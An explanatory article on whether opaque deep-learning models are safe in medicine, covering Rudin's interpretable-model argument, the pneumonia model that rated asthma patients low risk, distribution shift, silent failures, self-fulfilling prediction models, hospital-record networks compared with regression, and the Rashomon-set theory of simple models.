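# Opaque deep learning in medicine: failures, expert oversight and inspectable alternatives

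## What the charge against opaque medical models says

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program made of many layers of adjustable numbers learns a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Developers train such programs on X-rays, scans and hospital records, and doctors use them to find disease in images or estimate a patient's risk. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reported that by March 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had listed 1,016 medical devices that use artificial intelligence.

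Many of these systems are opaque models, or black boxes, which means that people cannot follow the route from input to output. The charge against using them on patients contains three claims:

- The failure claim: opaque models fail badly, and they fail silently, with no sign that an output is wrong.
- The oversight claim: opacity stops doctors and other experts from finding a fault and correcting it.
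- The cost claim: the extra complexity and computation often buy too little accuracy to be worth their price.

Each claim needs its own evidence. The failure claim depends on how models perform on new patients and whether simpler models perform any better on them. The oversight claim requires comparing what experts do when they can and cannot see a model's workings, and the cost claim requires running a simple model and a complex one on the same task. Critics do not all hold the three claims equally strongly. Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, warn that a black box can rest on spurious correlations that nobody detects until they cause errors, but grant that black boxes are often highly accurate and that simple scoring systems may fall short on complex data.

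### Cynthia Rudin and the New York manholes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the best-known proponent of the charge. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, which are designed so that a person can follow how they reach each output. She called it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least where the data consist of meaningful features such as age or a laboratory value. She also suggested a rule that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are.

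Rudin's view grew out of her work with the power company Con Edison, which wanted to know which of New York's manholes were likely to catch fire or explode so that it could repair them first. In an interview with the AI research outlet AIhub, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), she recalled that her first attempt, with a black box, was "a disaster" because it led her to recommend repairs that made no sense. She then switched to very simple models and showed them to the company's engineers, who helped her find faults in both the models and the data. One model depended on the number of neutral cables in a manhole. The engineers objected that this variable did not belong in the model, and their objection exposed a flaw in the database, she told Quanta Magazine in *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI’s Black Boxes*.

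*Analytics for Power Grid Distribution Reliability in New York City* (Rudin, Ertekin and colleagues, 2014) describes data that needed a lot of correction, including cable records going back to the 1880s and trouble tickets in which dispatchers had spelled "service box" in more than 38 ways. An experienced engineer, Steve Ierome, suspected that past minor incidents at a manhole were a sign of serious ones to come. The researchers at first could not read the tickets and did not trust them, but he turned out to be right. The final model ranked manholes by a weighted sum of their features, and the team added a "report card" that showed the history behind each prediction. In a blind test in the Bronx, the top 10% of manholes on the ranked list accounted for 44% of the serious events in 2009.

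Rudin says in the 2026 interview that accuracy ended up much better than the black boxes could have reached. In her 2018 paper, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the large improvements came when people interpreted the results, repaired the data and tried again. This supports the claim about expert oversight more than the claim that simple formulas are generally better. The evidence also comes from one project, described by the person who built the simple models, and nobody tested what engineers could achieve with a black box in the same amount of time. The project began in 2006, before deep networks came into wide use. Some parts of the system were also large, since the program that sorted the tickets used 5,000 to 7,000 variables for Manhattan alone.

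Rudin told AIhub that black boxes are generally fine where mistakes matter little, as in advertising, or where a human can correct or verify the output. Her medical example is software that outlines organs on a scan. A doctor can lay the outline over the image and redraw a bad edge, but a risk score alone gives the doctor nothing to compare it with. She also said that nobody yet knows how to make large language models interpretable, or even what "interpretable" would mean for them. She does not want to exclude neural networks from medicine. AIhub's *#AAAI2022 invited talk* (2022) summarises a lecture in which she said that they were the only technique that worked on raw data, while all methods performed about equally well on tables of data. For images, she builds neural networks with constraints that let a person follow how they reach a result.

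Opponents answer that proven accuracy is enough, since doctors already prescribe drugs such as lithium without fully knowing why they work. Rudin told Quanta Magazine that some used to yell at her after her talks, insisting that careful testing made interpretable models unnecessary.

### How a network produces a score, and why people cannot read it

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant b, and passes the total through a curve φ. Written out, the formula that Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, give for a neuron's output is

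o(x) = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ + b).

For an X-ray, the inputs are the brightness values of the pixels. The first layer of neurons works on those values, and each later layer works on the outputs of the layer before it, ending with a single neuron. The software converts that neuron's result into a score between 0 and 1 and flags the patient if the score exceeds a threshold that the developers chose. During training, the software compares the network's scores with the right answers for past cases, moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats.

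The number of weights soon reaches the millions. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 brightness values, so a single layer of 100 neurons that each take every pixel as input needs about five million weights. Practical image networks use fewer weights per layer by reusing small sets of them across the image, but they have many more layers.

Anyone with the model file can print its weights, but no weight means anything alone. A simple risk score adds the same two points for every patient over 75, whereas in a network the curves φ can damp a signal or let it through depending on the rest of the image, so the effect of one pixel changes with all the others. A radiologist who reads the weights therefore cannot tell whether a high score came from fluid in the lung or from a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data without being evidence of the disease.

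A model can also be opaque because it is secret. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Experts designed it from surveys, and its documentation suggests that people could understand it if the owner published it. Publication would remove that kind of opacity but would do almost nothing to make a network with millions of weights understandable. The failure of a simple but secret model is therefore evidence against secrecy, but it is little evidence about deep learning.

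Many developers hope to keep the complex model and add a post hoc explanation, an account of an opaque model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. For images, this is usually a saliency map, a heat map of the regions said to have driven the output. Rudin objects that such explanations must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it. A saliency map also shows where the relevant pixels are but not what the network does with them. In one of her illustrations, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same on the same photograph.

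Her logical argument proves that some mismatch exists, but only experiments can show whether it is large enough to matter on a ward. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and checked 303,768 of each network's decisions across that hospital and sites in California and Vietnam. They measured how much each saliency map concentrated on the chest and added that measure to an error detector based on the network's confidence. This never improved the detector's score by more than 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For one network, maps focused on the chest were associated with slightly more errors at the original hospital but fewer in Vietnam.

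### Measuring accuracy

Suppose a model checks 1,000 patients on a ward, 100 of whom have a disease. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients the model flags. At 80% sensitivity, it flags 80 of the 100. Specificity is the share of healthy patients it leaves unflagged. At 90% specificity, it leaves 810 of the 900 unflagged and wrongly flags the other 90. But a doctor who sees a flag wants to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who have the disease. Here it is 80 out of 170, or 47%.

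Sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold the developers choose, but the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that the model scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the AUROC measures only ranking, a model can have a high AUROC and still give every patient twice the correct risk. Checking calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates, reveals that error. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20% should turn out to have the disease. Any of these measures can make a model look better than it is if the test patients come from the hospital that supplied the training data. External validation is stricter because it tests the model on patients from places or times that were not used to build it.

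### When the patients change

Statisticians write x for what the model receives about a patient, y for the true condition, and P for how often things occur. Distribution shift is a difference between the patients, equipment or practice that a model was trained on and those it meets in use, or in symbols a change in the joint distribution P(x, y). Guan and colleagues separate three cases:

- P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. Developers train a model on elderly patients and a hospital uses it on younger ones, though the same findings still carry the same risk.
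- P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same. An outbreak makes a disease far more common, though each sick patient looks as sick patients did before.
- P(y|x) changes. New guidelines redefine a disease, so a patient with exactly the same findings now gets a different diagnosis.

In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) argue that several parts of the data distribution usually change together in healthcare, and that statistics alone may not show how to fix the problem. In their hypothetical example, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital, and reweighting the data does not help because the hospital uses different monitors whose measurements need recalibrating.

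Deep-learning models often lose accuracy when the data shift. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a systematic review of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology, which found that 81% were less accurate on external data and that nearly a quarter had an AUROC at least 0.1 lower. These figures include no comparison with simple models, which can also get worse as data change. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which both regression and machine-learning models of 30-day hospital mortality lost calibration over time.

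A change in P(y) alone is enough to spoil a good model. Take the one from the ward to a clinic where 20 of 1,000 patients are sick, and leave its sensitivity and specificity as they were:

| | Ward | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients in 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Correct flags (80% of the sick) | 80 | 16 |
| False flags (10% of the healthy) | 90 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 14% |

The model and the appearance of its flags are the same in the clinic as on the ward, but six out of seven flags are now false. The same would happen with a blood test or a score that a nurse adds up by hand, so the model's opacity does not cause the problem. Nor does opacity prevent a correction. The odds of disease are 20 to 980 in the clinic and 100 to 900 on the ward, so the clinic's odds are 9/49 of the ward's. Multiplying the ward's odds for a flagged patient, 80 to 90, by 9/49 gives the correct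 odds for the clinic, 16 to 98. This calculation requires knowing the local rate of disease, but it does not require inspecting the model. Even so, developers' usual workflows neglect this kind of shift, according to *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026).

### Silent and catastrophic failure

A silent failure is a wrong output with no sign, such as low confidence or an error message, that it is wrong. *Loud or Silent?* (2026) contrasts it with loud failure, in which the output shows uncertainty that a monitor can detect. The X-ray experiment by Chapagai and colleagues provides a stark example of silent failure. One network's sensitivity for edema, a build-up of fluid, fell from 42% at the original hospital to under 1% at Stanford, where it detected one in 121 radiographs with edema. Its AUROC there was still above 0.82, so it still ranked patients well,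 but almost all those with edema scored below a threshold that the researchers had set elsewhere.

In the same experiment, confidence, measured as the distance between a score and the threshold, separated correct flags from wrong ones better than chance, but its AUROC never exceeded 0.69. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, had already compared a range of confidence measures on four biomedical tasks and found none that reliably prevented silent failures.

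The performance of a whole system can also decline without anyone noticing. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four systems in clinical use whose developers left them unchanged. For the one that predicted transfers to intensive care, AUROC fell only from 0.82 to 0.81 in the first six months. Its calibration slope, which should be 1, fell from 1.01 to 0.88 and later to 0.71, a sign that the high risks it predicted had become too high relative to the low ones. Staff who monitored only the AUROC would have noticed the decline late. That system used ordinary hospital records, so unnoticed decline is not limited to networks that read images.

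Most silent errors are not catastrophes. A medical model's error can reasonably be called catastrophic if it seriously harms a patient or is repeated across many patients. A single false flag that a nurse dismisses in a minute falls well short of that. A model whose threshold causes it to miss 120 of 121 radiographs with edema would be catastrophic in any hospital whose doctors relied on it to find them.

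## The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

In the 1990s, a project at the University of Pittsburgh tried to cut the cost of treating pneumonia by finding patients who could safely recover at home. Hospital care cost 18 to 28 times as much as home care, according to *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005). After a simpler model linked asthma to a lower risk of death, the project's members decided not to try their neural network on patients. The project became a standard warning about neural networks because of that decision.

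### Eight models and 14,199 patients

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models on the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. The researchers built the models using 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352, about a tenth of whom died. Each record held 46 findings, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. One of the models was a neural network with a single hidden layer of eight neurons and about 600 weights, so it was opaque but not deep. The researchers considered its opacity a weakness, partly because it was hard to add medical knowledge that was missing from the training data.

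The researchers took the patients each model rated safest and counted how many had died. When about 30% of patients were selected this way, the death rate among them was under 1.5% for all eight models. These rates stayed within one percentage point of one another at every setting from 10% to 60%. A study would have needed about 450,000 patients on average to show a reliable difference between another model and logistic regression, the usual weighted-sum method in medicine. One model used only nine findings and ten numerical parameters, few enough to fit on a paper form.

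*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) used the same patients and reported AUROCs. The table shows its figures beside those from the 2005 study, which used a second group of 2,287 patients and predicted "dire outcomes", meaning death, severe complications or certain admissions to intensive care.

| Model | AUROC for death (14,199 patients) | AUROC for dire outcomes (2,287 patients) |
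|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.774 |
| Neural network | about 0.86 | 0.863 |
| Rule learner | – | 0.851 |
| Simple Bayes | – | 0.854 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | – |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | – |
| Additive model | 0.854 | – |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | – |

The network's large lead over logistic regression on the second group is misleading. The same regression method scored 0.829 when Cooper and colleagues trained it on 800 patients instead of 1,601. Simple Bayes, which combines findings as if they were independent, came within 0.01 of the network, a difference that was not statistically significant. The winning model was an average of ten networks, each with 15,104 weights.

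### Why asthma looked protective

The project's rule learner searched the data for rules that a doctor could read. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of a rule that predicts low risk if a patient is under 23 and has a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5. The project's doctors wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients labelled low risk. One set of rules achieved this. It labelled 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients low risk, and 15 of those 1,521 had died.

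According to Caruana and colleagues, the rule learner also produced a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than others. Doctors expect the opposite. The researchers traced the pattern to the care that asthma patients had received:

1. Doctors usually sent patients with asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care.
2. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients.
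3. The database recorded who died, but the models had no input for the care that had prevented deaths.
4. The models therefore gave asthma patients a low risk. A hospital that used the scores to decide whom to send home would have removed the care that made the risk low.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of asthma patients die when treated in intensive care but 20% would die if treated at home, while 11% of other patients die in hospital. The records contain the 5% and the 11% but cannot contain the 20%. The models estimated P(death | findings, usual care), but the decision required P(death | findings, home care). More records from the same hospitals would only make the 5% estimate more precise. Testing the model on held-out patients would not reveal the error, because those patients had received the same care.

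Cooper and colleagues recognised the general problem in 1997. Their database contained only hospital patients, so they had to assume that anyone with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They suggested checking this by giving a model to randomly chosen clinicians and comparing their patients with those of the other clinicians. The 2005 study included people treated at home but still relied on the assumption. Its network recommended home treatment for 394 of 686 test patients, 132 of whom had been in hospital. The projected saving of $1.48 billion a year depended on such patients doing equally well at home.

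The network was the most accurate model, which made it a strong candidate for the clinical trial the researchers planned. Caruana and colleagues explain that the team rejected it because, if the rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, the network surely had too. The team could correct that error, for instance by deleting the asthma input, but worried about similar errors that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women also received unusually aggressive treatment, for example, the network might rate pregnancy as protective. The team chose logistic regression instead because, although it had learned the same asthma pattern, anyone could find the asthma weight and change it.

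This account appeared about two decades after the events. Caruana had worked on the original project, but the 1995 and 1997 papers mention asthma only as an input variable. The pattern is well supported, since Caruana's team found it again when they fitted a new model to the same patients. Its explanation is less certain. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022), which Caruana co-wrote, says only that researchers suspect earlier care was the reason.

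### Reading and editing a risk curve

The 2015 model was a generalized additive model, which adds up separate contributions from a patient's findings:

g(E[y]) = b + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the probability of death, p. The function g converts p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The constant b is the baseline, each fᵢ is a curve for one finding, and each fᵢⱼ covers two findings that interact, such as age and cancer. Ordinary logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs. Caruana and colleagues built the curves from many small decision trees, which split patients at cut-off values. They then searched for pairs that explained the remaining error and kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. The finished model had 56 terms, and a doctor could view each as a graph.

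The age curve is flat at about −0.27 up to age 50, reaches zero at about 70 and climbs to +0.35 at 86. A contribution of +0.35 multiplies the odds of death by e^0.35, or about 1.4. Consider an 86-year-old with asthma whose other findings contribute nothing. The baseline of −2.20 corresponds to a 10% risk, and the asthma values are invented:

| | Original model | Asthma term deleted | Asthma term redrawn |
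|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Age 86 | +0.35 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| Asthma | −0.40 | 0 | +0.40 |
| Total log-odds | −2.25 | −1.85 | −1.45 |
| Predicted risk of death | 9.5% | 13.6% | 19.0% |

A hospital that admits everyone with a risk above 10% would send this patient home under the original model and admit them under either edited version. Deleting the asthma term means that asthma has no effect on the predicted risk, while redrawing it makes asthma increase the risk. The +0.40 has to come from a doctor's judgement, because the records contain no asthma patients who stayed at home.

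Other curves revealed problems that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death, perhaps for the same reason as asthma. The heart-rate curve looked odd, and the researchers found that the database coded normal values as zero, which left no rates between 40 and 120 in the data.

Editing such a model used to require programming. Wang and colleagues built GAM Changer, a browser tool that lets a doctor select part of a curve and flatten it, smooth it, make it rise steadily or delete it. The tool shows how each edit changes accuracy and which patients it affects, and users can undo any edit. It works only on additive models, so it cannot edit an image network.

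With a physician's advice, the researchers deleted the asthma effect from the pneumonia model. They also smoothed a sudden rise in risk between ages 86 and 87 and raised the predicted risk for people over 100, whom the model had rated about as safe as patients 30 years younger. This last change affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the tool, a disproportionate number of them women, and lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004.

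A second model, trained on data from 26,564 children, predicted who would receive treatment for sepsis, so it could reflect doctors' suspicions as well as the disease. A physician removed dips in predicted risk at high temperatures, fearing that a child could die because their temperature fell within a dip. Many very low blood pressure readings were probably errors, but the physician raised their risk scores anyway because a false alarm seemed safer than a missed case. Wang and colleagues wrote that a large hospital would adapt the edited model for use, but they did not measure its effect on patients.

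Experts can also disagree about edits. When seven data scientists tried the tool on a loan model, some raised part of a curve that others thought should stay as it was. One warned that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

### What readability contributed

The asthma case supports the claim about expert oversight much better than the claim that opaque models fail badly. The network harmed nobody because the team never used it on patients. The rule learner, logistic regression and the additive model all made the same error, so it was not specific to networks. The readable models made the error easier to find and correct.

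The rule learner exposed a likely fault in a network trained on similar data, so developers could use an opaque model on patients and train a readable one only to check it. They could also switch "no asthma" to "asthma" in patients' records and see how the network's scores changed. But that test only helps someone who already suspects asthma. A readable model may also miss patterns that a more complex one has picked up, and the team rejected the network because of this possibility.

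People still have to examine a readable model, and they can miss patterns in it. The rule sets in the 1997 comparison contained 204 rules on average, and researchers on the original project overlooked the patterns for lung disease and chest pain. Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They looked at the terms that contributed most to the scores of three patients instead of trying to examine the whole model.

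Even a carefully read curve does not show cause and effect. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) considers adding a feature closely correlated with asthma and retraining the pneumonia model. The new model would probably show that asthma by itself raises the risk of death. Each curve would accurately describe its own model, but the apparent effect of asthma would depend on which other features the model included.

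The fitting method can also change a curve. Caruana and colleagues fitted a second additive model using splines, which are smooth curves. Its AUROC was only about 0.01 lower, but its age curve lacked much of the detail in the tree-based one, which jumps at 67 and again at 86. The researchers thought the extra detail was probably real, though they were less sure about the second jump. They suggested that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently, in which case the jump at 86 would reflect past care, as the asthma effect did. Wang's team later smoothed out that jump because it could lead a hospital to deny care to patients just under 86.

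### Accurate predictions that cause harm

Caruana (2017) argued in a lecture that even a model with an AUROC of 0.95, trained on a million patients, is unsafe until a human expert has understood and edited it. Such a review would catch a pattern that contradicts medical knowledge, as the asthma rule did, but a model consistent with everything doctors know can still cause harm when they act on its predictions.

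van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give a hypothetical example. A hospital that offers radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer wants to treat fewer of them. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the speed of tumour growth, and it reserves treatment for patients with the best prospects. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But those tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who benefit most.

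Suppose a hospital gives radiotherapy to 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones. Six months later, 40 of the first group and 60 of the second are alive, and the model's AUROC is 0.60. If the hospital stops treating fast-growing tumours, only 20 patients in that group survive. Twenty more people die, but the AUROC rises to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates now differ more. The paper proves that the AUROC cannot fall if the treatment helps both groups and doctors reserve it for patients with good predicted outcomes. The proof covers a simplified case with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. Reserving treatment this way harms patients if everyone used to receive it and helps them if no one did, so the AUROC alone doesn't show whether the change was harmful or beneficial.

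Calibration does not solve the problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has not changed any group's outcomes, so it was useless for making decisions.

The pneumonia model would have failed differently, because it would have reserved hospital care for patients with bad predicted outcomes. In the same simplified setting, withdrawing a helpful treatment from patients rated low risk lowers the AUROC. Monitoring could therefore have revealed the error, but only after asthma patients with low risk scores had died at home.

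Retraining can make a self-fulfilling prediction worse. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, imagine a model that gives a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure a 9% chance of survival. Doctors offer ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood, only to patients with a predicted chance of at least 10%. Patients like this one die without it, their deaths enter the training data, and the updated model predicts a 0% chance.

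Treatment can also make a correct warning look like a false alarm, as when a model warns that a patient's blood pressure will drop and staff prevent it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the same effect in models that predict hospital readmission. A decline in measured accuracy, like the one Kopanitsa found in a model of transfers to intensive care, may therefore mean either that the model is failing or that staff are using it well.

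None of this depends on opacity. The radiotherapy model has one input, and its curve would look right to any cancer doctor. Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced.
- *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) recommends looking beyond accuracy to the outcome that doctors want, such as quality of life in palliative care. In its experiments, changing only the rule for acting on a model's predictions greatly changed the outcomes.
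- Balcarcel and colleagues favour models that estimate a patient's outcome under each possible treatment. These ideally need data from randomised trials. With ordinary records, developers must assume that they have accounted for all the important differences between treated and untreated patients.

Balcarcel's team also recommends trials that randomly assign hospitals or clinical teams to work with or without a model, although such trials are slow and expensive. Cooper and colleagues cite a controlled trial with 1,743 patients in which giving clinicians a pneumonia mortality model's predictions reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients.

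## Hospital-record models: what extra computation buys

Electronic hospital records contain test results, prescriptions, diagnoses and often doctors' and nurses' notes. Prediction models built from them have typically used about 27 variables, which researchers had to choose and clean by hand for each new task. In *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records*, Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues (2018) tested whether deep networks could make better predictions from the whole record.

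The team, from Google and three American universities, used 216,221 hospital stays by 114,003 adults in San Francisco and Chicago. They split each record into tokens, such as a drug name or one word of a note, and put the tokens in chronological order. The records contained almost 47 billion tokens. They trained three kinds of network on these sequences and averaged the predictions. The test patients were a random tenth from the same two hospital systems, so this was not external validation.

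The networks predicted death in hospital, unplanned readmission within 30 days, a stay of at least a week, and the patient's diagnoses. For the first three outcomes, the researchers built comparison models from existing clinical scores. The table lists AUROCs for predictions of death and long stay made 24 hours after admission, and for predictions of readmission made at discharge.

| Outcome | Networks, hospital A | Older score, hospital A | Networks, hospital B | Older score, hospital B |
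|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Readmission | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Long stay | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.74 |

At a threshold that caught 80% of deaths, staff using the networks would have had to check seven or eight patients for each one who died, compared with 14 or 15 using the older score.

This comparison changed both the model and the data. The older score for predicting death used 28 inputs, while the networks had tens of thousands. To separate the two effects, the study's supplement also tested logistic regression with all the available variables. Lecture slides from Mahidol University describe two versions of this regression, one that ignored when events happened and one that sorted them into five periods, from the past day to more than a year ago. *Language Models Are An Effective Patient Representation Learning Technique* (2020) reports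 that logistic regression came very close to the networks or within the margin of error on all three outcomes. Most of the networks' lead therefore seems to have come from the extra data, which a much simpler method could also use.

But that regression was not easy to interpret. *Deep Learning on Electronic Medical Records is doomed to fail* (2022), an essay by a developer who had worked on such models, describes a logistic regression in which cervical smear tests strongly lowered the predicted risk of heart failure. The developer spent two days finding out why. Doctors don't recommend the tests for women over 65, around the age when heart failure typically begins, so a smear test indicated that a patient was younger.

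Rajkomar's team also tried to show what their networks relied on. One patient, a woman with metastatic breast cancer, died ten days after admission. The deep learning model had predicted a 19.9% risk of death, compared with 9.3% from the older score. A display highlighted relevant items in her record, including fluid around the lungs and antibiotics. But the highlights came from separate networks, each trained on one type of data, so they did not show how the full model had reached its prediction.

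### Simple and complex models on the same task

A 2019 systematic review by Christodoulou and colleagues compared the accuracy of machine learning and logistic regression. It found no difference in studies with a low risk of bias but did find one in studies with a high risk, according to *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction after percutaneous coronary intervention*. Bias here means flaws in how researchers selected patients or built and tested their models. A later review of stroke models, *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy*, found a mean AUROC of 0.83 for regression and 0.81 for machine learning. The machine-learning results ranged much more widely, from 0.65 to 0.98.

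A complex model can also look good because it was compared with a poor one. Wolfrath, Wolfrath and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Baseline Models*, re-examined published models and built carefully tuned simple alternatives for four of them. One of the four was a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, trained to detect heart disease on data from only 303 patients. The team's own version of it was more accurate than logistic regression on patients from the original hospital (90% against 87%) but less accurate at other hospitals (70% against 74%).

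Another published network predicted deaths from COVID-19. Fewer than 2% of the patients had died, and the original researchers had not adjusted their simple models for this imbalance. When Wolfrath and colleagues gave deaths more weight in training, logistic regression and an additive model both reached an AUROC of about 0.83, compared with about 0.7 for the network. These few examples show that weak comparisons occur in prominent papers, but not how often.

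The gap between simpler and more complex models can be small even with much larger datasets. *Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis* (2025) used 1,604,422 emergency visits by children to train models and 719,298 later visits to test them. The models used information from the first four hours of care to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within 48 hours. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.92, and boosted trees, which add together the outputs of many small decision trees, had 0.94. Given one child who develops sepsis and one who does not, regression assigns the higher risk to the wrong child about 8% of the time and boosted trees about 6%. That difference could matter in a busy emergency department, but the study did not test whether either model improved care.

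Other studies have found larger gains. In *Development of an early-warning system for high-risk patients for suicide attempt*, a deep network scored 0.769 on a group of patients followed forward in time, compared with 0.702 for boosted trees and 0.604 for logistic regression. *Dynamic predictions of postoperative complications* compared a deep network with random forests, which average many decision trees, using only information from before surgery. The network had the higher AUROC for all nine outcomes, including 0.89 against 0.84 for death in hospital. Random forests are also hard to interpret, so this result does not show how much accuracy an interpretable model would have lost.

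| Task | Logistic regression AUROC | More complex model AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Death within 90 days of stomach cancer surgery | 0.75 | 0.77 (combination of models) |
| Heart disease, new hospitals | 0.80 | 0.77 (transformer) |
| Death from COVID-19 | about 0.83 | about 0.7 (neural network) |
| Sepsis in children | 0.92 | 0.94 (boosted trees) |
| Suicide attempt | 0.604 | 0.769 (deep network) |

The first three rows come from Wolfrath and colleagues. They also discuss a 2019 sepsis competition in which teams trained models on data from 40,336 patients at two hospitals. The top five teams all scored below zero for clinical usefulness at a third hospital, even though the winner's AUROC had been 0.868 in tests on the training data. Wolfrath and colleagues think simpler models would probably have been more consistent, but could not test this because the third hospital's data were not public.

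### The Rashomon set and the theory of noise

Rudin has tried to explain mathematically why simple models so often match the performance of complex ones. She starts from the statistician Leo Breiman's observation that many different models may fit the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

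Let L(f) be the share of patients in a dataset that a model f classifies wrongly, and let f* be the best model of the kind under consideration. The Rashomon set contains every model f for which

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε.

If the tolerance ε is 0.01, the set contains every model whose error rate is within one percentage point of the best.

Noise in the outcomes enlarges this set. An outcome is noisy if patients with identical records can have different results, perhaps because one of them later catches an infection. A simple way to represent noise is to flip each patient's outcome with probability ρ, where ρ is less than ½. A model's expected error then changes from L to

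L + ρ(1 − 2L),

so the gap between any two models shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ρ. Suppose a complex model makes 5% errors and a simple one 8%. With ρ = 0.3, the figures become 32% and 33.2%. If ε is 0.02, the simple model was outside the Rashomon set before the flips and is now inside it.

Noise also makes the remaining gap harder to measure. In a test on 1,000 patients, the typical sampling error for the complex model's error rate grows from 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points, which is larger than the 1.2-point gap between the models.

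Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, a paper Rudin co-wrote, connect noise to simplicity in four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample of patients to another.
2. Complex models fit some of this chance variation, so they do worse on new patients than on the training data.
3. Developers notice the drop when they test on held-out patients, and they switch to a simpler class of models, such as shallower decision trees.
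4. In the simpler class, a larger fraction of the models are nearly as good as the best one. Developers may then find an even simpler model among them.

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) gives a geometric argument for the last step. Suppose a wiggly curve fits the data well and is surrounded by a ball of similar curves that fit almost as well. If the ball is large enough, it will probably contain a smoother curve. This works only if simple models can closely approximate the complex ones. A large Rashomon set therefore guarantees a simple and accurate model only "under suitable assumptions" (*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, 2019).

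The theorems in Semenova's paper have conditions of their own:

- The proof that noise increases variance covers yes-or-no outcomes, with each prediction counted as simply right or wrong. Besides uniform random flips, it covers some less regular kinds of noise.
- The proof that good models make up a larger fraction of shallower decision trees assumes yes-or-no inputs and a limit on their number. Each final group in a good tree must contain clearly more correct than incorrect predictions, and some of the inputs must be too poor to produce a good tree by themselves.
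- A direct proof that noise enlarges the good fraction covers ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights. The noise there is in the inputs instead of the outcomes.

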